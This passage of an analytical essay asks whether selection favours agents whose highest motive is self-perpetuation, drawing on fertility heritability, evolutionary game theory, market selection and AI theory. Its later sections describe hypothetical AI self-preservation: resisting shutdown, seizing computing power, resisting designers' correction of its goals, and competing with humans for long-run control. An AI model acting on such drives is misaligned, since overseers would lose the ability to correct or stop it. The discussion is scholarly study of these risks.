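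The decline in birth rates is a clear example of a proxy failing. For most of human history, a desire for sex and an attachment to children once they were born were enough to keep people reproducing. Contraception let people have sex without conceiving, and many stopped having large families even though they still had both drives.

Contraception also allows the best defense of the selection argument. If sex no longer leads automatically to children, people who actively want children should have more of them. If that desire is heritable, it should spread, and selection would be replacing a proxy, the desire for sex, with something closer to a desire for self-perpetuation.

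Collins and Page tried to work out how much difference this could make. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, Collins and Page (2018) start from the UN's forecasting model, which assumes that fertility eventually fluctuates around a long-term average once a country has completed its transition to small families. They replace that assumption with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

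change in fertility per generation = h² × (F − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and F is the average number of children in the family that a child grows up in. F is larger because more children grow up in big families than in an equal number of small ones. If three women have zero, two and four children, the average woman has two, but the average child grows up in a family with 3.3 children. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences.

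Collins and Page set h² at 0.3, near the middle of the estimates for modern populations, and a generation at 30 years. They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts. F then equals f + 1, so under the equation fertility rises by 0.3 children every generation, apart from random variation.

| Median projection for 2100 | UN method | With heritable fertility |
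|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

(The fertility figures are for 2095–2100. The UN has since cut its own population forecast for 2100 to 10.2 billion.)

There is decent evidence for the heritability. Among Danish women, it was close to zero before the transition to small families and rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during it. That makes sense if people's preferences matter more once they can control how many children they have. An American study that Collins and Page cite found heritabilities of 0.24 to 0.76 for the number of children people desired, thought ideal or expected. In one Danish cohort, the 8.8% of people with at least four siblings had 15.1% of the children born to that cohort by the end of 1994.

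The steady rise is harder to believe. If the equation captured everything that matters, fertility should already have been climbing for decades in the countries that completed the transition first. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) looked at how many children women had over their whole lives, which is a better guide than births in a single year because women may be delaying having children. Where this number has fallen low, it hasn't rebounded. *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition*, an Institute for Family Studies article sympathetic to the prediction, still described the paper that made it as "permeated with strong assumptions".

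The Poisson assumption is one of them. The gap between F and f is the variance in family size divided by the average. If the average is 1.8 children and the variance is only 1.2, because many couples stop at two, the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.67, and the rise per generation shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 children.

Culture is a bigger problem, because it can change much faster than genes. World fertility fell by more than one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, about three times as much as the breeder's equation would add in the same period. Much of that fall was in countries where families had still been large. Collins and Page acknowledge that their projections assume no new way of life will lower fertility further. They mention a model by Kolk and colleagues in which fertility falls and then recovers, as people who still want large families despite the alternatives become more common.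 But even in that model, a steady supply of new lifestyles can keep fertility low.

New lifestyles can also change which genes selection favours. Wealthier people tended to have more children before the demographic transition and now tend to have fewer, at least among women. Selection can't build up a trait over ten generations if the trait helps people reproduce only in the first two.

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether selection would lift fertility back above replacement. In *How Long Will Population Fall*, on Overcoming Bias, he compared the Collins and Page projection with other papers, which caution that fertility may keep falling to far below replacement if heritability is left out. Collins or Page replied there that the question was fair and that heritability pushes fertility up, but that how it interacts with culture needs more research.

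Selection could also work through culture. In a paper discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote* (2026), the economists Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa modelled groups that pass on their values to their children. In their simulations, groups that have many children and keep most of them in the group, especially religious communities, make up a growing share of the population until the total population grows again.

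That could take a long time. Suppose 1% of people belong to a community that averages 2.4 children per woman, while everyone else averages 1.5. Ignoring early deaths and the slight excess of boys, the community multiplies by 1.2 each generation and the rest by 0.75. If nobody moves between the two groups, the community needs almost ten generations, or nearly 300 years, to reach half the population. By then the total population has fallen to about 12% of its starting size. If a quarter of the community's children leave and nobody joins, the community multiplies by only 0.9 and shrinks as well. Besides having more children than its neighbours, the community has to keep enough of them and go on having large families while everything around it changes.

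A rebound in fertility is therefore plausible in the long run, but there is little sign of it yet, and biology doesn't guarantee it. Even if one happened, it wouldn't show that selection had favored a desire for self-perpetuation. Collins and Page don't specify which heritable trait would cause a rebound. Their candidates include a desire for children, conscientiousness, the ability to gather the resources that attract a mate, and physiology. Members of a religious community might also have large families because they believe God wants them to.

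Even a strong desire for children is a proxy for passing on genes, since adopting a child can satisfy it. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, which very few men do. Selection can favour any motive if the behaviour it caused led to surviving offspring in past environments. The motive that leads to the most offspring after contraception could also stop doing so if the environment changed again. Collins and Page suggest that this might happen if virtual reality became so attractive that it changed how much, and in what ways, people interact.

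## Which preferences survive in mathematical models?

The biological cases suggest that any motive can survive selection if its results are good enough, but we can't vary only the motives of real animals and people while holding everything else fixed. Economists can do this in mathematical models. In two bodies of theory, they have agents who want different things compete, and work out which agents remain. Winning means leaving more successors in the first and ending up with the wealth in the second.

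### Preferences that other players can see

Economists call the first theory the indirect evolutionary approach, which *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) traces to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari. In older evolutionary models, each individual has one fixed action. In the indirect approach, individuals have preferences and choose the action that best satisfies them, given what others do. Their actions earn payoffs, which represent fitness, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. An individual's preferences affect its fitness only through behaviour, both its own and that of others who react to those preferences.

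A payoff maximiser's only goal in these models is its own fitness. It is the closest thing in economics to an agent whose highest motive is self-perpetuation, so it provides a fairly direct test of the motive claim.

The following game simplifies one in *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007). Two firms make the same product at no cost. Each decides how many units to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both firms want only profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Neither could earn more by changing its output while the other still makes 4.

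Now suppose the first firm also cares about volume, as if every unit were worth 3 more than its price. The rival knows this, so it expects the first firm to produce more and cuts its own output. The first firm makes 6 units, the rival makes 3, and the price falls to 3. The first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The first firm therefore earns more than either firm did when both cared only about profit.

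| Preferences | Outputs | Price | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| First firm adds 3 per unit, and the rival knows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| First firm adds 3 per unit, and the rival doesn't know | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both add 2.4 per unit, and both know | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

A profit maximiser can't earn the 18 just by making 6 units. A rival that expects it to maximise profit will make 4, so the price will be 2 and the 6 units will earn only 12. The preference for volume raises the firm's profit because it commits the firm to a high output that the rival has to take as given. Owners can create the same commitment by paying a manager partly for sales.

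Revenge can work in a similar way. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, asks why anyone would retaliate when the damage can't be undone. Retaliating leaves a person worse off than doing nothing, but people known to retaliate may be harmed less often.

### Why payoff maximisers generally don't take over

Heifetz and colleagues proved that the advantage of a visible bias is not a quirk of one game. Let τ measure how far a player's preferences depart from its payoff, so that τ is zero for a pure maximiser. As τ moves slightly away from zero, the player's payoff changes for two reasons:

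change in payoff = (effect of own action × change in own action) + (effect of rival's action × change in rival's action)

The first product is zero at τ = 0 because a maximiser has already chosen its best action, so a small change in that action has almost no effect on its payoff. The second product is almost never zero, because the rival doesn't choose its action to benefit the first player.

In the example, a firm that adds only 0.3 per unit raises its output from 4 to 4.2. If the rival stayed at 4, this increase would lower the firm's profit by 0.04. But the rival cuts its output to 3.9, which adds 0.42 to the firm's profit, for a net gain of 0.38.

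In almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, a small bias in one direction or the other therefore raises a player's payoff in a population of maximisers, as Heifetz and colleagues show. So the population won't converge on pure payoff maximisation under any process in which types with higher payoffs become more common. The theorem doesn't identify which bias wins. It assumes that players can see each other's preferences, that they choose from a continuous range of actions instead of a short list, and that every degree of bias is present at the start.

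In the example, the stable bias is 2.4. Once every firm has it, each earns 11.52, down from the 16 it earned when all were maximisers. But a lone maximiser would earn only 10.24, so no firm gains by dropping the bias alone. When the products help each other sell, as printers and ink do, a bias can raise both firms' profits. If each unit the rival sells raises a firm's price by 0.5, the stable bias is about 1.09, and each firm's profit rises from 64 to about 66.6.

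### Hidden and faked preferences

A firm whose bias is hidden earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would earn as a maximiser, so the case for biased preferences depends on how much others can see of them. In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya compared different degrees of observability in games with finitely many actions. If preferences are hidden and players meet at random, stable preferences lead to a Nash equilibrium of the underlying payoffs. Nobody could then earn more by changing only their own action, so everyone behaves as a payoff maximiser could.

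If players can see each other's preferences, selection may not favour payoff maximisers, even in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Players who cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else can invade a population of maximisers, because they do no worse against maximisers than maximisers do, and better with one another.

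In real life, preferences are partly visible. Suppose the firms see each other's preferences in one meeting out of ten, and both know when this has happened. In the other meetings, the rival assumes it faces a maximiser. A bias of 3 gains 2 in the revealing meetings but loses 2.25 in the rest, for an average loss of about 1.8. A bias of 0.3 gains 0.38 in the revealing meetings and loses only about 0.02 in the rest, for an average gain of just under 0.02. Low visibility therefore eliminates large biases in this example but lets small ones survive. Heifetz and colleagues found that biases can also survive when players observe each other's preferences with some random error, though they could show this only for a specific game.

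Mimics are a more serious threat. If others reward a cooperative disposition, a mimic can gain by faking one, collecting the reward and then defecting. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* therefore lets the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve alongside preferences.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes another kind of invader, a mutant that copies the residents' behaviour when it meets them but acts efficiently with its own kind. Such mutants can invade a population whose preferences lead to wasteful behaviour. This undermines many earlier results, including the stability of the mutual bias of 2.4 in the example, where both firms would earn more by producing less. But the mutants have to recognise one another and keep two ways of behaving, which may be harder to learn and carry out than a simple preference. If this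 disadvantage outweighs the benefit of acting efficiently, the simple preference survives.

### Partly moral preferences

Concern for others can evolve even if nobody can see anyone else's preferences. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) identifies two main ways for such preferences to become stable. Either individuals can see each other's preferences, or those with similar preferences tend to interact with each other.

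In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) model which preferences survive when people tend to meet others of their own type. They assume that people meet in pairs and that each person's preferences are private. Let σ be the chance that a member of a very rare type meets someone of the same type. If people meet at random, σ is zero. For siblings with an inherited trait, σ is 1/2, which equals their relatedness in Hamilton's rule. σ can also be above zero because people live near others who share their upbringing.

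Alger and Weibull put almost no restriction on what people might want. The preferences that turned out to be stable have a particular form:

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the payoff from doing x when the other person does y. The second term is the payoff a person would get if the other person did the same thing. It gives weight to doing what would be right if everyone did it, an idea from Immanuel Kant. The weight κ is the degree of morality. A person with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and a person with κ = 1 ignores what the other person is likely to do.

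Their main theorem is that the stable degree of morality equals σ. People with this degree of morality resist invasion by any rare type that behaves differently, provided they have a single best response to their own behaviour. A purely selfish population is unstable whenever σ is above zero and selfish people behave differently from people with the stable degree of morality.

They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. People with κ up to 1/4 always defect, and those with κ of at least 2/3 always cooperate. Those in between cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). When σ is 1/2, the stable κ is also 1/2, so people cooperate two-thirds of the time.

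| Type, when σ = 1/2 | Payoff against residents | Payoff against own type | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, κ = 1/2 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Rare type that always cooperates | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Rare type that always defects | 5.67 | 3.00 | 4.33 |

The defectors exploit the residents but meet other defectors half the time. The unconditional cooperators do well together but lose too much to residents who defect. The residents do better than both, although none of them is trying to maximise fitness.

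If σ is below 1/4 in this game, stable moral types always defect, so selfish people do exactly as well. Morality also makes no difference when a person's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, as for someone alone on an island.

The result takes the matching process as given. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), preferences also determine whom people pair up with, so how often similar people pair up can change as preferences evolve.

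### Which traders keep their wealth

In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that a business will prosper if it happens to behave as though it were maximising returns, whatever drives its decisions, and that other businesses will tend to lose resources. This is the behavioural claim applied to firms. Economists long accepted it, along with a similar argument about investors, without a formal proof.

The "market selection hypothesis" is Lawrence Blume and David Easley's name for the idea that markets move resources towards rational decision-makers. Their models have no births or inheritance. The traders live forever, and only their wealth grows or shrinks. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) warn against pushing the biological analogy further, since markets have no obvious counterpart to genes.

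In each period, chance determines how much of a single good each trader receives, for example through a good or bad harvest. Markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event and so can insure against anything or bet on it. Traders differ in three respects:

- Their discount factor, written β, is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. A higher β means more patience.
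- Their beliefs are the probabilities they assign to events.
- Their payoff function describes how much they value additional consumption, which also determines their attitude to risk.

*If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that only discount factors and beliefs determine which traders survive in complete markets. A trader fails to survive, or "vanishes", if her consumption falls towards zero.

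The case of logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, is easy to calculate. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* gives the ratio of two traders' consumption after t periods as

c₁/c₂ = k × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (p₁/p₂)

where k depends on their starting wealth, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the traders' beliefs assigned to the events that have actually happened. If both traders are always accurate, p₁/p₂ is 1 and only patience matters.

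Suppose the traders have discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95 and consume equal amounts at first. With logarithmic utility, a trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each period, so the first consumes 4% and the second 5%. The ratio of the second trader's consumption to the first's is multiplied by 0.95/0.96, or about 0.990, each period, so it halves about every 66 periods (ln 2 / ln(0.96/0.95)).

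| Period | Less patient trader's consumption relative to the other's | Less patient trader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 66 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 220 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 440 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 660 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

The less patient trader becomes poor here because the total is fixed. If the total grew by more than about 1.05% per period, she would consume more every period even as her share shrank towards zero, as in the population that grew without limit.

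Traders with wrong beliefs lose wealth by betting too much on events that rarely happen. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ ρₛ ln(ρₛ/qₛ)

Here ρₛ is the true probability of event s, and qₛ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for an accurate trader and rises as her beliefs get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. The table applies this to traders who bet on a fair coin.

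| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 50% | −0.041 |
| 0.96 | 55% | −0.046 |
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 |
| 0.96 | 60% | −0.061 |

Patience can therefore make up for mistaken beliefs. The patient trader who believes in a 55% chance of heads drives out the less patient trader with correct beliefs, but the patient trader who believes in a 60% chance doesn't. If the patient trader with correct beliefs is also in the market, the other three vanish.

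In complete markets, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect whether she survives. Each trader buys claims until the last unit of consumption in every possible future is worth its price to her. The ratio of that unit's value to one trader to its value to another then changes over time only through their discount factors and beliefs. If this ratio grows without limit, the first trader's consumption must be approaching zero, because only someone with almost nothing values one more unit that highly. Her attitude to risk affects how quickly her consumption falls, but not whether it approaches zero. The proof assumes that total supply stays within fixed bounds, and Blume and Easley note that the result can fail if supply grows or shrinks too fast.

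### When the market result fails

The theorem doesn't hold when markets are incomplete. Suppose a trader can't insure against losing her income and wrongly believes she is likely to lose it. She may save more than an accurate trader and grow richer because of her mistake. Blume and Easley show that payoff functions can then affect survival, and that the market may fail to select for accurate beliefs. This is a serious limitation, since nobody can insure against everything.

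Attitude to risk also matters if traders can't choose how much to save. As *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* recounts, Blume and Easley's 1992 model fixed everyone's saving rate. The best rule for long-term survival was to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, and a well-informed trader who followed it eventually held all the wealth. An equally well-informed trader with a greater or smaller appetite for risk could lose to her.

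*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses the replicator equation to model competition between less rational traders and more rational ones. In the model, whether the less rational traders persist depends on how the two types affect each other's returns and on which type faces higher frictions, such as trading costs. However, Blume and Easley had already objected that economists often choose the replicator equation for markets out of habit. They argue that it is at best a special case that may describe imitation under unlikely assumptions. Traders can lose wealth without anyone imitating their rivals.

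The same trader can survive in one market and fail in another. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which builds on Blume and Easley's market model, finds that when traders follow fixed investment rules, a trader's survival depends on her rivals' rules as well as her own.

A 1999 model by Dutta and Radner, which Blume and Easley also discuss, offers better support for the selection argument. In this model, a firm maximises profits by maximising the expected value of the dividends it pays, counting later ones for less. A firm that does this will almost surely fail at some point, because it pays out money that it could have kept to cover a run of losses. Other rules give a firm some chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all old firms will eventually be ones that didn't maximise profits.

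In this model, behaviour that favours the firm's survival beats behaviour that favours its owners. But selection acts on the rules for paying dividends, not on the reasons for following them. A family that holds back dividends because it dislikes extravagance would do as well as managers who want the firm to last forever.

### What a desire for fitness would add

In the first theory, payoff maximisers do best when preferences are hidden and people meet at random. But Alger and Weibull point out that even then, no type can be stable against every other type, because there is always a possible mutant that wants something else but behaves the same way and earns the same payoff. For example, a firm that makes 4 units because it likes the number 4 earns as much as one that makes 4 units to maximise profit.

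In complete markets, a trader's survival depends on her patience and the accuracy of her beliefs, whatever she plans to do with her wealth. Someone who saves to pursue her values later can do as well as someone who saves for the sake of having more. But Blume and Easley's traders can't die, so they have no reason to protect themselves, and the model can't show that self-preservation is useless.

Delegation could rescue the motive claim. Heifetz and colleagues note that a player who wants only its own payoff can gain by appointing a delegate with different preferences. An owner who cares only about profit can hire the manager who loves volume and collect the 18. A desire for fitness could then survive in players that create agents without it. But this works only if the rival believes that the owner won't overrule the manager, so to benefit, the owner has to give up control over the decision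 that its desire for profit would otherwise have determined.

A desire for fitness might also help when the game keeps changing, just as a direct desire for descendants might help an animal whose proxy desires no longer lead to reproduction. Critics have long complained that economists tailor the preferences in these models to a single game, and a preference for sales volume that is profitable in one market could be ruinous in the next. But if others could see that an agent wanted only fitness, the agent would still lack the commitments that made the biased firm successful.

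What people build can affect which preferences spread. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the indirect approach to a population that includes conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if others do. It finds that AI designed to act morally creates selection pressure against the preferences that make such AI valuable. But for some mixes of people, the direction of selection is undetermined, because the same mix can settle into different patterns of behaviour that favour different types.

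## Can an agent persist while valuing something else?

An agent that can plan ahead has a reason to stay in existence even if it doesn't value existing. One that wants to prove theorems, for example, will usually prove more of them if it is still running next year. This is the central objection to the motive claim. If it is right, nearly all capable agents in the far future may protect themselves, but we couldn't infer from this what they ultimately value.

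### Survival as a means

Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain "drives" whatever their design, meaning tendencies that will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that wants only to play chess, with no fear of death or love of power. Like the scheduling AI in Freestone's essay, it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, perhaps by breaking into other machines, because that would improve its game. And it has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone changed that goal to playing checkers.

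Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal.

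Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The preference is bizarre, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, for instance by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, a highly intelligent AI might want only to calculate the digits of pi. If both theses are true, this AI could behave for a long time much like one that wanted only to survive.

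The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and Bostrom allows that some of them may not last. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still argue that selection will eliminate most possible goals.

Self-preservation helps an agent achieve its goal only if the goal extends into the future and no available replacement would pursue it better. A program whose only goal is to finish tonight's calculation has no reason to exist tomorrow. If a faster program would calculate more digits of pi, the pi-calculating AI has a reason to delete itself and make room. Bostrom therefore considers keeping one's final goals more fundamental than survival, at least for software that can easily copy itself or move to another machine. Such an agent can change in almost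 every other way as long as it keeps its goal.

An agent can even change its goals when doing so serves its present ones. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its goals, then reveals this to others so that they won't attack. The same kind of commitment made visible biases advantageous in the economists' games. An agent might also discard part of a complicated goal if that part isn't worth the storage it takes up. Bostrom's most familiar case is a couple who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

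### How foresight differs from selection

Instrumental convergence and natural selection can produce the same behaviour in very different ways. Suppose a region has a severe famine every 50 years. An agent that reads about the last one can start storing food before the next. It needs only a goal that famine would frustrate, not competitors, offspring or a history of failure. Selection can make food storage common only after agents without stores have starved, and only if the survivors pass on whatever made them store food.

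| | One agent's reasoning | Selection on a population |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Foresight and a goal that extends into the future | Differences between agents that affect their success and pass to successors |
| When it can work | Before the first danger | After some agents have done worse than others |
| What happens to final goals | The agent usually tries to keep them | Goals that lead to less growth lose share |

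Omohundro similarly contrasts competition with self-examination as ways of correcting an agent's weaknesses. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without improving its situation by its own standards. Rivals in a market or an ecosystem can punish such a weakness only after they learn to exploit it. An agent that examines its own design can look for all its weaknesses in advance and fix those worth fixing.

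Foresight therefore partly substitutes for selection. If every agent works out what survival requires and does it equally well, their final goals don't affect their growth, so selection can't favour one goal over another. The selection argument then works only if some difference remains that planning can't remove. For example, agents might fail to keep their goals as they change themselves, or some goals might take more resources to pursue or pass on.

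### When a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out when an agent that can rewrite its own goals would choose to keep them. They represent goals by a utility function, which here gives each situation a score between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent acts in the world and can also choose its utility function for the next step. They describe a chess-playing AI that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

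Some numbers make the choice clearer. Suppose the AI wins half its games, a win scores 1, and each game counts for 10% less than the one before. Carrying on as it is has an expected value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5. If it types the command, every situation will satisfy it completely, so it will have no reason to play well. Suppose it then wins only 5% of its games. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which would evaluate the command differently:

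| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for how the change will affect its actions | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might damage its goal by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because its future self would be worse at winning chess games.

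Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes to itself, such as replacing slow code with faster code that does the same thing. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

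The theorem supports Omohundro's prediction about goal preservation, but only for agents that foresee what a change will do to them and judge it by their present goals. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions will modify it, and how. It doesn't cover changes that others make to the agent, or an agent that leaves its goals alone but tampers with the program that reports whether it has won. A realistic agent also protects mistaken goals as firmly as good ones, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct an error in its utility function.

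Everitt and colleagues warn that the hedonistic agent, once every situation satisfies it, might care only about surviving to go on enjoying its rewards. Its highest motive would then be close to self-perpetuation, and it would have acquired that motive through a design flaw, without any competitors. They add that it might equally not care whether anyone shut it down.

### Copying a rival's strategy

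An agent that keeps its goals perfectly might still lose to rivals that care only about power. Bostrom warned that the case for his convergent goals becomes more complicated when an agent faces others of similar strength. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examined an assumption that would remove much of this worry. It holds that for any strategy an AI with harmful goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want.

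The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which an extra piece is never a disadvantage. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

The argument extends to agents in general. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips, another wants to fill it with happy lives, and a third wants only to perpetuate itself. Each controls a third of all resources. The first two can do whatever the third does to expand. They can build the same factories, develop the same weapons, and put off making paperclips or happy lives until their position is secure. If all three are equally capable, each should keep about a third, so the outcome would depend on their starting resources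 rather than their values.

Christiano offered this as an assumption that an argument might rely on, and he knew it could fail. One problem is that people also care about the present, so he suggests counting only the resources that each side devotes to the long term. Suppose people and a harmful AI each control 50 units of resources. The AI invests all of its units, while people invest 60% of theirs and consume the rest. People then hold 30 of the 80 invested units, or 37.5%. If both sides invest equally well from then on, that share stays the same. Impatience therefore reduces people's share only once, as long as they don't keep consuming more than the AI.

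The computer scientist Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, thought this reply too glib. A one-time loss could still take away much of what the future might have held, and people might regret it if they had thought harder about their long-term preferences. He also pointed out that nobody can copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. An AI that defers to its users' mistakes could therefore lose ground to an AI that pursues its own goals. Christiano agreed that people could mess up the long-term future, and particularly worried that they might hand their resources to an unsafe AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

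The board game is also zero-sum, while in a war both sides can lose. An agent that doesn't mind destruction can threaten to destroy what others value, and they can't make the same threat back. People also need food, clean air and protection from disease, while an AI might need only electricity and hardware. Copying a rival even fails when the rival's strategy is to use up the resources they are competing for. If burning a star's energy gets an agent to the next star slightly sooner, an agent that cares only about spreading will burn it. An agent that wants happy lives could do the same, but then it would have no energy left to support them.

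### The cost of faithful successors

The plan to compete now and enjoy the results later has another weakness. By the time it's safe to start making paperclips, the agent may have replaced itself thousands of times, and it needs the last version to want paperclips as much as the first did. Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows that a realistic agent would want this. It doesn't show that the agent can achieve it, which would require a less capable version to predict how a more capable one will behave.

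An agent that wants to preserve its values can test its successors, study how they work or reject designs it doesn't understand, but all of this takes time and resources. An agent that accepts any powerful successor can skip these checks and adopt new designs as soon as they work. Other agents can't copy this competitive advantage without risking the values they are trying to preserve.

The problem also arises outside the design of new AIs. People sometimes give money to charity while young because they fear becoming less generous. Some religious believers avoid ideas that might weaken their faith. Both precautions limit what a person can accumulate or learn, and someone who doesn't mind changing can do without them. Countries have faced a similar choice about colonies. Britain lost its American colonies, but its language and much of its law spread across a continent.

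In this argument, an agent is *autopoietic* if its actions can be expected to increase the number and influence of similar agents. The definition concerns behaviour rather than motives, so an effective paperclip maximiser can qualify. Successors that are more similar to the agent preserve more of whatever made it successful, but ensuring similarity takes resources. Selection may therefore favour less value stability than agents could achieve.

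A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent that does no checking doubles its resources every generation, but 20% of its successors drift to other values. For every 5% of its resources that it spends on checking, that figure halves. If c is the share spent on checking and d is the share of successors that drift, then the part of its line that keeps its values multiplies each generation by

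2 × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

| Spent on checking | Successors that drift | Growth of the faithful line per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | × 1.60 |
| 5% | 10% | × 1.71 |
| 7.5% | 7.1% | × 1.72 |
| 10% | 5% | × 1.71 |
| 20% | 1.25% | × 1.58 |
| 30% | 0.3% | × 1.40 |

The lineage grows fastest when the agent spends about 7.5% on checking its successors and accepts that 7% of them will drift. An agent that spends 30% to get near-perfect successors does worse than one that never checks.

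The model can also include a permissive agent, which is content with any powerful successor. It doesn't check its successors and counts all of them as its own, so its line doubles each generation. If it starts with the same resources as the most efficient careful line, it will have 99% of the two lines' combined resources after about 30 generations.

The permissive agent succeeds in the way Spiegelman's RNA did, by leaving a great many descendants that are unlike it. Unless some successors drift back, only about one in 800 of its descendants will still share its other values. The careful agent's values will have almost nine times as much backing as the permissive agent's original values.

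Permissiveness also has to be heritable. If 20% of successors lose their indifference to their own successors' values, just as they lose other values, then the permissive type multiplies by only 1.60 and the careful type overtakes it. In this example, permissive agents do better only if fewer than 14% of their successors lose that indifference. The rate might be that low, since "let something powerful come after me" is a simple attitude that fits many sets of values. But the case for permissive agents depends on this extra assumption.

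A permissive rival's advantage depends on how many resources checking takes. If a program can copy itself exactly and verify the copy using 0.01% of its resources, a permissive rival that starts with equal numbers would need about 46,000 generations to reach 99% of the population. This gives software an advantage over animals. But verifying an exact copy only shows that nothing has changed, which doesn't help an agent that wants to replace itself with something much more intelligent.

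Some AI designs might make it easier to preserve a goal by keeping it in a separate component while the rest of the system improves. Current AI systems don't separate the goal this neatly. Even if one did, leaving that component unchanged wouldn't guarantee that the improved system would interpret it in the same way.

Recklessness is probably most advantageous where there are unclaimed resources or unexplored designs. A lineage that arrives first can grow quickly, and successors with new designs are harder to check. Where others have already claimed everything, the average lineage can't grow, so there is less to gain by rushing. Selection might therefore favour loosely preserved values during rapid expansion and more stable ones afterwards. This is speculative, since nobody has measured how much effort a highly capable AI would need to verify its successors.

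### The claim that existence is the only final goal

Anthony Berglas (2014) goes further in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, claiming that every agent has only one ultimate goal, to exist. In his account, an apple tree makes apples because people look after trees with juicy fruit, and an AI makes paperclips because the people who built it would otherwise turn it off.

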